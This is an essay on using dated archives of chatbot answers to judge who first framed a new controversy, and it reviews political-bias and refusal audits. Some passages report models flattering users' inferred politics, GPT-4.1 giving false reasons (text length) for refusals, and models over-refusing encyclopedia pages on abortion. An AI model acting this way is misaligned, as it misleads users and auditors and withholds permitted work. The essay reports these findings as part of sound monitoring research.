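# Dated archives of chatbot answers on new controversies as evidence of who framed an issue first

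## What an archive of chatbot answers could establish

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about politics and public disputes for hundreds of millions of people, but few of those answers enter a public record. Unlike a newspaper's past coverage, a chatbot's answer to a question can't be looked up later if nobody asked the question at the time. Some researchers and archivists have therefore begun to put the same questions to chatbots on a schedule and keep the dated answers. *Ask Me Twice* (Graham, 2026) describes an Internet Archive project that does this. When the public comes to see a new issue in a particular way, such an archive might help show whether a chatbot presented it that way before people did.

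Evidence of what a chatbot said can disappear quickly. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) compared how two releases of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, discussed abortion. In February 2026, Grok 3 seldom took a position, but when it did, it tended to side with the user, whether liberal or conservative. In July, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservative users but not liberal ones. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so the comparison exists only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations.

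The models that some developers publish for download are a partial exception, since anyone who keeps a copy can ask an old model a new question years later. But this does not reproduce the product that people used, because the instructions, filters and search results that surrounded the model on a given day are gone.

### Terms

Timoneda uses *model* only for the trained system and *assistant* for the product a person opens. The assistant includes the model, the developer's standing instructions, the filters around the model, the software that serves it, search tools and a memory of past chats. ChatGPT is an assistant, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it. The company can replace the model without renaming the product, so two answers from ChatGPT three months apart may come from different models.

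A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which the text it learned from contains little or nothing. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *WARC-GPT* (2024), which introduces a chatbot for exploring web archives, lists the cutoff among the limits of relying on training alone. A model with a January cutoff has learned nothing from its training about a strike that began in March. With *retrieval*, software fetches web pages or documents and adds them to the prompt, the text from which the model produces its answer. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *WARC-GPT on Tour* (2024) explains the technique. The same model can then repeat an argument from a newspaper column about the strike hours after the column appears, so an early cutoff does not prove that an answer owes nothing to recent human writing.

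The standard account of *framing* comes from communication research. *Framing* (Entman 1993) defines it as to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. A framing can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's example is the "cold war" framing in American news, which treated foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. Entman also recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a small change of presentation had a large effect. Subjects were told about a disease expected to kill 600 people, and 72 percent chose a programme described as saving 200 of them, while 22 percent chose the same programme when it was described as letting 400 die.

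A framing is a way of presenting an issue that defines what kind of problem it is, who is responsible or what should be done. Two writers can share a framing without using any of the same distinctive words.

*Diving in Magma* (Venturini, 2010) describes controversies as beginning when the parties discover that they cannot ignore each other and ending when they work out a solid compromise. In an *emerging controversy*, even the vocabulary and the opposing positions are unsettled. *Humans Distilled* (The World of Chinese, 2026) reports one in China in the spring of 2026. Soon after the education influencer Zhang Xuefeng died on March 24, a digital imitation of him, built from public interviews and writings, appeared on the software platform GitHub. Some called this "cyber resurrection". Critics preferred "cyber tomb raiding", a term that contains an accusation. Another GitHub project, for imitating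 departed coworkers using their emails and chat logs, went viral and introduced the phrase "refining a colleague". A researcher writing questions at the start of the year would probably not have thought of any of these terms.

### The case for continuous monitoring

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article by Metaxa and Engler (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that assistants are hard to study with occasional tests because they are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized ("DEEP").

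"Dynamic" covers several kinds of change. Assistants generate answers with some randomness, so the same question can bring two different replies within a minute. They may also draw on web pages that change from day to day. Developers adjust the model or its standing instructions, sometimes without announcing it. These changes have very different implications for dating an idea, but a difference between two stored answers does not show which kind of change caused it.

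Most chatbot answers vanish after use. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, disappear when the user closes the page, and so do ChatGPT's replies to people who have not logged in. Subscribers may keep a longer history, but the company holds it.

Metaxa and Engler use "embedded" to mean that a model usually reaches the public inside a larger system. Two services that advertise the same model can answer differently because each adds its own filters. A version that runs on a phone is probably smaller and less capable than one that runs in a data centre. An answer obtained through a developer's programming interface is therefore only indirect evidence of what people saw in the app.

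Personalization makes it harder still to identify a single answer. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) points out that most standard tests put one question at a time to a model with no memory of earlier exchanges, whereas ChatGPT stores and uses facts about its users. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports on a study of five models in which the context of earlier interactions made four of them more agreeable, and a condensed profile of the user had the greatest effect. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk and then asked about abortion. Anthropic's Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5 percent or less of its answers to everyone else. An archive compiled only from blank accounts therefore records only the answers an assistant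 gives when it has no stored information about the user.

Metaxa and Engler's criticism of audits, in which outsiders send a system controlled questions and analyse the replies, is that most are done only once. Repeating the same questions daily or weekly can reveal undisclosed changes, show when they began and let researchers compare companies over the same period. Their main example is AI Watchman, which Metaxa helped develop and which is described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). AI Watchman repeatedly asks models to reproduce encyclopedia text on 421 social topics and counts the refusals. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began to refuse material on abortion medication, at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill restricting the medication. A week later, Metaxa and Engler write, the refusal rate was back to normal.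 An audit in August or October would have missed the episode. They caution that such data cannot prove what caused a change.

The obvious objection to monitoring is its cost, since it means sending many questions to many systems in many languages, and repeating each one. Metaxa and Engler also expect that some companies may sue researchers, and they ask legislators for legal protection.

They make a strong case for archiving answers, but mainly to study how assistants affect politics. Dating a framing requires the full text of an answer, saved when the dispute had barely begun, to a question that gave the framing a chance to appear. A count of refusals does not help with this.

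### An invented example

The following case is invented. A claims handler at a freight insurer dies in January. The firm has built a chatbot from her emails, call notes and messages, and keeps it running under her name to advise colleagues and customers. Her family finds out, and a local reporter publishes the story on March 2. On March 5 an archivist's scheduled script asks a popular assistant what is at stake in the case. The stored answer describes the chatbot as "unpaid posthumous labour". The earliest newspaper column anyone later finds with that phrase appeared on March 26. Other commentators treat the case as a matter of inheritance or impersonation.

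| Framing | What kind of problem it is | Who is responsible | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid posthumous labour | The firm profits from work that it does not pay for | The employer | Pay the estate or stop using the chatbot |
| Inheritance | Nobody has settled who owns the know-how in a dead person's messages | Legislators and those who draft employment contracts | Give the heirs the right to decide |
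| Impersonation | People deal with a machine that bears a dead woman's name | The firm, for misleading them | Label the chatbot clearly or rename it |

The facts are the same in all three framings, and a critic of the firm could use any of them. Scoring answers only as for or against the chatbot could not distinguish between the framings.

### The claim and its four conditions

The claim at issue has the form "assistant A offered framing F before people did". In the invented case the assistant appears to be three weeks ahead. For the claim to hold, four conditions must be true:

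1. The answer is authentic and its date is correct.
2. The framing was a regular part of the assistant's answers at the time.
3. The framing is absent from earlier human writing.
4. The assistant did not take the framing from a person.

Authenticity and date come first because everything else depends on them. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and a file's date may only record when somebody last copied it. If the insurer answer dates from April, there was no three-week lead.

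The assistant's answers vary randomly, so it matters how regularly a framing appears. Suppose the assistant frames the case as one about unpaid labour in one answer out of 200 and as one about inheritance in nearly all the others. The archivist may have happened to save the rare one. A single authentic answer shows that the assistant produced the framing once, by March 5, but not that it regularly gave that framing to people who asked about the case.

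The invented case may well fail the condition about earlier human writing. A search for "unpaid posthumous labour" might find nothing before March 26, but people had already expressed much the same idea in other words. The University of Helsinki's *Dead Labour*, an essay by a cyberpsychologist, takes Marx's term for the machinery and tools left by past generations and applies it to the data of the dead. It discusses a Canadian university that was still teaching with a professor's recorded lectures two years after his funeral, and asks why only Hollywood should have rules against such reuse. Divon and Pentzold (2025), in *Artificially alive*, studied 50 cases of AI "resurrection" and coined the term "spectral labor" for the way others extract and sell the data and likeness of the dead without their consent. *Commodifying death* also draws on research about digital labour to analyse platforms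 that profit from reanimated people. The assistant may therefore have been the first to use the phrase, but years after others had introduced the framing. A search can establish only a *first-detection date*, the earliest date on which a framing appears in the records searched, and someone may have used the framing before then.

An assistant could have taken the framing from a person in several ways. It may have learned the framing in training, from essays like these. It may have retrieved the reporter's story of March 2, in which a relative perhaps complained that the firm was still getting work out of her for nothing. The question itself may also have supplied the framing. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics, swapping one contested term for another without changing the substance of the question. The swap reversed the side that the model supported in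 16.9 percent of matched pairs for models with downloadable weights and in 4.2 percent for closed ones. The experiment measured which side a model took, not how it framed the issue, but if changing one term can reverse a model's position, a leading question can plausibly supply a framing too. If the archivist had asked whether the firm should pay the dead woman's estate, the idea of unpaid labour would have come from the archivist.

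A framing can be missing from earlier writing and still come from a person, because a user may type in an idea that nobody has published. An assistant can also reach a framing found in an earlier essay without copying it, by combining general facts about wages and chatbots. In that case, people still had the framing first.

### Precedence, origin and influence

*Precedence* means that a framing appears in one record before it appears in another. In the invented case, the archived answer has precedence over the newspaper column if both dates are right, regardless of why it came first. *Origin* is where the framing came from, and it could have reached the answer through training, retrieval or the question. *Influence* means that people adopted the framing because they met it in the assistant's answers.

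Entman locates framings in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the culture. An archive of chatbot answers holds only the texts. Entman warns that finding a framing in a text does not guarantee that it affected the audience. This is especially true of archived answers, because the March 5 reply may have gone only to the archivist's script. The columnist may have arrived at the same phrase independently.

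An assistant could also influence how people see an issue without being the first to frame it. It could pick up the labour framing from a little-known essay and repeat it to a million people who would never have read the essay. The assistant would then have done the most to spread a framing that people had used first. The effects could last if the public also adopted a term that came with the framing. Citing the sociologist William Gamson on "affirmative action", Entman writes that once the public has accepted such a term, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood.

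## What existing political audits record

Most political audits of chatbots measure which side a model takes, or whether it answers at all. The auditors score each answer and publish the averages. Some audit designs produce no text to archive.

### Forced-choice questionnaires

Many audits use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz written for people. As Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, the test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of their choices places them on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

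Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the rich are too highly taxed and allows only one of four labels as a reply. The model replies "strongly disagree", which scores −2 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The researcher then averages this score with those for the other propositions and reports the result. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used a scale of this kind and found averages between −1.23 and −0.42 for six recent models. The only record of the model's answer to the tax question is its label. An argument about inequality would have produced the same label as one about underfunded hospitals, and nobody can later tell which applied because the model wrote no argument.

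Averaging a model's answers into one political position loses more information. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, told 31 models to pretend to be American voters and answer 46 survey questions with a single word each. They placed the models on the same left-right line as the survey's human respondents, but that line accounted for only 32 percent of the variation in the humans' answers. They also compared the models with legislators and judges, and concluded that a small overall partisan preference can result from extreme views on different topics that cancel each other out. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also judge a single axis insufficient and recommend using several. Additional axes describe a position more precisely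 but do not record the reasons for it.

Fixed questionnaires make it easy to compare one release of a model with the next. Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu did this for ChatGPT in *"Turning right"?*, published in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, reports that they gave the Political Compass Test to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from three accounts, at the default randomness setting, and collected 3,000 responses per model. Desmarais, in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, instead describes over 3,000 repetitions of the questions with each model. The models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass, but the newer versions scored significantly further to the right.

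With that many repetitions, the shift is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is much less clear. According to Desmarais, the researchers raised different training data, interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot as possible causes. Hedrih quotes their conclusion that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets". Answers chosen from a fixed set of options can't identify the cause or show whether the newer models would have described the issues differently.

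### What changes when models answer freely

Röttger and colleagues object that the questionnaire format produces many of the positions it appears to measure. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, and 10 used prompts designed to force a choice.

In their first experiment, they showed ten models the propositions and the four options but did not require them to choose one. Four models never gave a valid answer. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most valid answers, for 75.8 percent of the propositions. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, but outright refusals were rare, since 63 answers presented arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one. A framing would appear in these arguments, but the test's scoring discards them as invalid.

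Next they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed in the other direction, which suggests that the format contributed more to the reversals than the issues did. The prompt still limited the answers by telling the models to take a clear stance. To compare the texts with the questionnaire answers, the researchers had GPT-4 reduce each text to "agree", "disagree" or "neither".

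Small changes of wording also affected the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The two results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. This doesn't refute the rightward shift in ChatGPT, because both models received the same questions. But the size of the shift, and perhaps its direction, could depend on the wording Liu and colleagues used.

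The models in those experiments are now old, but newer models' answers also change with how a question is presented. Törnberg and Schimmel varied only what the person asking said about themselves. When that person claimed to be a conservative Republican, GPT-5's Political Compass score moved from about −1.07 to +0.47, and five of the six models crossed from left to right. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the answers stayed much closer to the default ones. The researchers also asked the models who was likely to be asking a question that came with no such description. In 94 percent of responses, the model named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. A questionnaire may therefore elicit the answers a model gives to pollsters, which are poor evidence of what it tells everyone else.

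### Scores for open answers

Röttger and colleagues recommended that auditors test models in the ways people actually use them, check whether the results hold when prompts are reworded, and limit their claims to the setting they tested. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that many audits still rely on multiple choice or agreement ratings, while recent work has moved towards open-ended answers.

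Some of the same researchers built a test on these lines, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They collected 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations between users and chatbots, and combined them into 2.49 million prompts. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which the researchers call "framings". They use the word more narrowly than Entman does, to describe how favourably the user's request presents the issue.

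The answers are full essays, articles and poems. Another model rates each on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", or marks it as a refusal. The best of the 13 models tested as classifiers scored 0.77 on a measure of agreement with human coders, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. All eight models under test had a majority stance on at least 70 percent of the neutrally worded issues. This method measures stance clearly better than the questionnaire does, but it still reduces each answer to one of six categories, so an essay that condemns capitalism for inequality gets the same code as one that condemns it for pollution.

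*PoliticsBench* (2026) comes closer to natural conversation by putting models through role-play in several stages. It also gives each model a score, from −100 for the most conservative ideals to +100 for the most liberal. Seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39.

Other auditors have asked the public to judge slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Such ratings help show how the public perceives chatbots, but they are less closely tied to the text than a coder's label, because two people can find an answer slanted for different reasons.

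The Washington Post adapted this study in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper sent the researchers' questions to six models through programming interfaces and instructed them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked the phrases in each answer that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position and recorded whether the answer contained one or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had a model classify those answers. The model's classifications matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed relatively stable.

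The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40 percent, and Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, in 50 percent.

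OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the one-sided Gemini answers. Anthropic objected that the test does not resemble normal use, in which Claude has more room for context. This objection is especially strong for anyone looking for framings, because in 30 words a model can state a position and perhaps one reason, which leaves no room for a framing that would appear in the third paragraph of an ordinary answer.

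The Decoder argues that "left" and "right" may be too simple where one side's position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. The categories also hide differences within each side. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, and would have received the same code whether they had objected to its cost, the risk of executing an innocent person or killing as such. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. Its answer would also have counted as "both sides" if it had cited national security instead.

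### Repeating open questions for months

These open-answer audits each describe a single period, whereas Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Tunes*, repeated their questions weekly for 36 weeks. They wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real regulatory changes, and put them to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted to the right, often when a company released a new version. The abstract describes the shifts as small overall and larger for certain topics and models, but does not quantify them. The models also hedged more over time.

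This design suits a search for framings better than a questionnaire does, because its questions cover real policy changes and are repeated often. Asking 200 questions once a week for 36 weeks yields 7,200 answers from each model. But neither of the reported trends describes a framing. Nogueira and colleagues mention tariffs, for example, as a topic on which people hold several views. Over the 36 weeks, a model could switch from presenting a tariff mainly as a tax on shoppers to presenting it mainly as leverage in trade talks, and its score would not change if its balance between supporters and opponents stayed the same.

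Other repeated audits vary in how much text they collect. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen and colleagues (2025) suggest using their responses to study framing effects. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, instead asked for scores and a comment of at most 100 characters.

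### Refusal counts

AI Watchman counts refusals instead of scoring positions. Dai and colleagues took 401 topics for it from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 from research on censorship of the Chinese web. They matched the 421 topics to 3,121 English Wikipedia pages, used a single fixed revision of each page so that later edits would not affect the results, and machine-translated the pages into Chinese.

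Every two weeks a script sends the text of each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model, preceded by the words "repeat after me:". DeepSeek also receives the Chinese version. Each round takes about ten days, and each answer is dated the day its batch finished, so the model may have produced it some days earlier. Once a week the script also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful content.

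The software counts an answer as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase from a list, such as "I can't repeat". From mid-August 2025, if a GPT model rejected a page as too long, the script retried with the first 19,000 characters and counted a second rejection as a refusal.

| System | Share of pages refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% |
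| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |

These low averages hide large differences between topics. DeepSeek refused 30.9 percent of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics, while GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent. The reasons the models gave are unreliable. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 69.8 percent of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

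GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent between August 18 and September 1, 2025, during news coverage of the Gaza ceasefire negotiations. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from zero to 20 percent in the week of September 2, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent a week later.

The percentages come from small counts. GPT-5's refusal rate rose to 20 percent because it refused two more pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". AI Watchman sends each page only once per round, so a couple of chance refusals could have produced a similar jump.

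Dai and colleagues therefore ran some of the prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", a comparison page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in other ways the remaining 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though the regular round had recorded no refusal for that page, which shows that a single answer can mislead. The researchers concluded that abortion refusals probably did increase.

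The increase is harder to explain. The researchers think it could be connected to the Texas bill on abortion medication, but OpenAI had announced no policy change, and an unrelated update could have had the same effect. The rise in refusals about Israel is equally ambiguous because it appeared in one OpenAI model but not the other. The company may have been testing a new policy, or it may have adjusted GPT-4.1 for reasons unrelated to Israel.

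When a model repeats a text as the prompt asks, its answer cannot reveal the model's own framing. For example, if GPT-5 correctly repeats the Wikipedia page on the death penalty, the answer contains Wikipedia's framing. A refusal adds one to the audit's count of refusals.

The method's failures are more informative. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat text about Taiwan, it instead described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China", a framing that was not in the prompt. AI Watchman's refusal rate does not count this answer because it contained no explicit refusal. Some refusals also contain a framing. GPT-5 declined to repeat one of the abortion pages on the grounds that it contained "potentially dangerous procedural details", which presents an encyclopedia article as a safety hazard. These passages appear only in the stored answers, since the graphs show only rates.

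### Same position, different framings

Suppose an auditor asks two models whether the freight insurer in the invented case should be free to keep running the chatbot it built from the dead claims handler's messages. The two answers below, also invented, show what a position score does not measure.

Answer A reads: "No. The firm is still getting work out of her and paying nobody for it. It should pay her estate or switch the chatbot off."

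Answer B reads: "No. Customers believe they are dealing with a woman who is in fact dead. The firm should take her name off the chatbot or switch it off."

| What an auditor could record | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on a four-option questionnaire | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Stance on the five-step scale in *IssueBench* | 5, only con | 5, only con |
| Refusal | No | No |
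| Kind of problem | Unpaid work | Impersonation |
| Who is wronged | The dead woman's estate | The customers |
| What should be done | Pay the estate or stop | Rename the chatbot or stop |

The first three rows are identical. If one assistant gave answer B in March and answer A in April, a graph of its position would be a flat line and would not show the first appearance of the labour framing.

Two answers can also define the problem in the same way but take opposite sides. A third answer might say that the firm paid the woman for every message she wrote and owes nothing more for using them. Like answer A, it treats the case as a question of pay, but it sides with the firm. A stance score would record a complete reversal between the two.

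On old issues, a position score carries some information about framing because each side has familiar arguments. In the United States, an answer coded as left-leaning on taxes is more likely to mention inequality than the burden on business. On a new controversy, nobody yet knows which arguments belong to which side. A coder following the Post's method would have to decide whether objecting to a chatbot that bears a dead woman's name is left-leaning or right-leaning, and no party has taken a position that could settle it. Some audits avoid such decisions by comparing a model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans in opinion surveys, as Törnberg and Schimmel did for 1,540 questions, but this works only after a pollster has asked the public the question.

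Full text does not have this limitation, because coders can apply categories that did not exist when the assistant answered. An archivist who kept answers A and B can sort them by framing in April, when columnists have begun to write about unpaid posthumous labour, but could not do so with only the two scores of 5.

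## Choosing questions while a controversy is still forming

The most useful answers for dating a framing are those an assistant gives before anyone knows that the issue matters, when nobody has a reason to ask about it. An archivist therefore has to write questions about disputes that don't have names yet, most of which will never become controversies.

### Fixed lists and lists from the news

The simplest approach is to write the questions once and reuse them. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen and colleagues put a structured survey of more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. With a fixed list, changes in wording can't explain a difference between the August and October answers to a question. But the list covers only what its writers thought to include. Most of AI Watchman's 421 topics,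 for example, are a polling organisation's existing research areas.

Lists based on what people already ask chatbots have a similar gap. To find the issues for *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of real conversations, and a model classified about 32,100 of them as relevant to politics. Software then sorted similar prompts into groups of at least 15. Only 61 percent of the relevant prompts ended up in a group, and the researchers drew their issues only from the groups. The first few questions about a new controversy would probably have been left ungrouped.

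The alternative is to take new questions from the news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, had a model write 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's BBC reports in six languages. Over 14 days in February 2026 they put 2,100 questions to six assistants. This method picks up an issue on the day the news source reports it, which may already be too late. Suzgun and colleagues used the top 15 articles from each regional service, and a local reporter's story about a freight insurer would probably not be among them. By the time the issue reached the top 15, columnists might have settled on a framing. Replacing the questions every day also leaves no record of how answers to the same question change over time.

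### A mixed list, step by step

Opinion researchers have long combined the two approaches. Marsden, Smith and Hout (2020) explain in *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century* that the General Social Survey has repeated a core of questions word for word since the 1970s to track trends among American adults. In 1977 it added modules on new subjects, each meant for a single round, and many questions first asked in a module later joined the core. An archive of chatbot answers could work the same way, with a permanent core and a changing set of new issues. The numbers in the steps below are illustrative.

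The archivist first needs sources that mention a dispute before the national press does, such as local newspapers, court filings, petitions and trade forums. Software platforms are useful too, since the Chinese project for imitating departed coworkers appeared on GitHub.

Software can help sort this material. Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia (2026), in *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*, studied French news articles on hydrogen energy and on climate change. Their software grouped articles by similarity of meaning and set aside those that fitted no group. Some of these outliers stayed isolated, but others were early articles on a topic that had not yet formed. One article, published on April 25, 2025, about storing hydrogen in German salt caverns, appeared two weeks before its topic formed. The researchers trained a model to recognise such articles using only what was known on the day of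 publication. On articles published later than those it was trained on, the model scored 0.76 for hydrogen and 0.80 for climate on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Flagging every outlier would have scored 0.29 and 0.14.

Those results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers left out articles on which their similarity measures disagreed. They had also chosen the two subjects in advance, whereas an archivist doesn't know which subject to collect. Some topics may give no usable warning. *BackTrend* (2026) looked back at 25 scientific topics that had matured by 2024 and found no verifiable early signal for seven of them, even after wider searches.

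The archivist should use a rule to decide which issues to add, such as including any dispute that two unrelated sources mention within seven days. The rule must not depend on what chatbots say, because choosing issues for their striking chatbot answers would fill the archive with cases in which the chatbot seems to have been early. A log of rejected candidates lets others check for this bias.

The threshold can be low because false alarms are cheap. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports average costs of 1.7 to 17.5 cents per answer, depending on the model, for ordinary voter questions with web search switched on. Even at the higher price, sending one assistant ten prompts on each of 20 candidate issues would cost $35.

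An archive should record the **first-query date**, the day on which the archivist first asks a given assistant about the issue. It should also record when the signals appeared and the question's exact wording. *OKBench* (2025), a system that generates test questions from daily news, gives each set a version so that later researchers can refer to the same one. An archive could give its question list a new version whenever the list changes.

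Archivists need to question chatbots about a new issue frequently at first, because human commentary changes fastest then. They could ask daily for two weeks and weekly after that, and include control questions whose answers should not depend on the news.

The archivist could retire issues by a fixed rule, say by dropping those that the signal sources no longer mention after six months and moving the others into the permanent core, where questions are asked monthly. The General Social Survey is a poor model because, according to NORC, which runs it, questions from its modules return on no regular schedule. If archivists return to an issue only when it becomes interesting, the gaps in the record will fall in the quiet periods when a framing may first have appeared.

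In the invented insurer case, the local story of March 2 would be the first signal. If the family started a petition on March 4, that would be the second signal, and the first query could go out on March 5. Daily queries would continue until March 19.

### Wording that supplies the framing

A question's premise can influence the answer more than its terms do. *Framing the Narrative* tested opposing premises as well as contested terms. For example, one immigration question might stress pressure on public services, and another the contribution to economic growth. Opposing terms moved the answers an average of 0.74 points apart on a five-point scale of political stance, and opposing premises moved them 1.14 points apart. For eight of the ten models, premises had a larger effect on free text than on multiple-choice answers. The researchers caution that these shifts may partly reflect discussion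 of the premise rather than a change in the model's position. That is just as damaging to an archive of framings, because the premise ends up in the answer either way.

Assistants also repeat factual errors from a question. When Suzgun and colleagues added subtle false details to questions about real news, models that had answered 88 to 96 percent of normal questions correctly got only 19 to 70 percent of the altered ones right. The most vulnerable model accepted the false details 64 percent of the time.

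Three prompts about the dead claims handler show how this affects the evidence. The first gives only facts: "A claims handler at a freight insurer died in January. The firm has built a chatbot from her emails, call notes and messages. It runs under her name and advises colleagues and customers. Her family has found out." The second adds a neutral question to the same facts, and the third adds a leading one.

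| Prompt | What the wording supplies | What it shows if the answer treats the case as unpaid labour |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | The facts, with no hint that anything is wrong | The assistant raised the labour framing unasked |
| Facts, then "What, if anything, is at stake here?" | A hint that there may be a problem | The assistant offered the framing to someone looking for issues |
| Facts, then "Is the firm still using her labour without paying for it?" | The labour framing itself | The assistant can discuss the framing once a user introduces it |

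An answer to a prompt that states only the facts would be the strongest evidence, but it may contain no framing, since the assistant might offer condolences or ask what the user wants to know. Even a bare description requires choosing details, and these can suggest a framing. "Under her name" points towards impersonation, and mentioning the family points towards inheritance. Repeating the prompt without the name would show how much the impersonation framing depends on that detail.

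The neutral question is likely to produce more usable answers, though often as lists. An answer that opens with unpaid labour is better evidence than one that mentions it seventh, after privacy and data security, so the archivist also needs to record where in the answer it appears.

The leading question is still worth asking, even though it can't show that the assistant offered the labour framing. If the labour argument appears only in answers to this prompt on March 5, the assistant could develop the idea when a user raised it but was not offering it to people who merely described the case. The answer can also be evidence that the assistant introduced a different framing. For example, it introduces impersonation if it replies that the real problem is customers who think they are dealing with a living woman.

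Each stored prompt therefore needs a note of the framings it contains. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) labeled its bank of 2,000 political questions in a similar way, with one column for the topic and another for the political lean of the wording. For a new controversy, descriptions such as "mentions pay" or "mentions the family" would have to replace "left" and "right".

### A worked case: the ISD election test

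The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and online manipulation, used both open and leading questions to test assistants before the 2026 US elections. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 generic and 5 adversarial prompts for each of ten states. In June 2026, they put all 200 to six assistants in English and Spanish, producing 2,400 responses.

The generic prompts imitated voters' questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" Seven were standard across the states, and eight dealt with a state's own rules or recent changes to them. Current and former election officials advised on whether these prompts reflected voters' real concerns. The adversarial prompts were leading questions about past controversies and recurring false or misleading claims. One was "Why is Michigan against cleaning its voter rolls?"

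The assistants refuted the claims in 91 percent of their English answers and 89 percent of their Spanish ones. Only 4 of the 300 English answers affirmed a claim. But an answer can refute a claim and still keep its framing. If a user asks how many noncitizens vote in Ohio "without getting caught" and the assistant replies that hardly any do, the answer still presents the election as a question of fraud.

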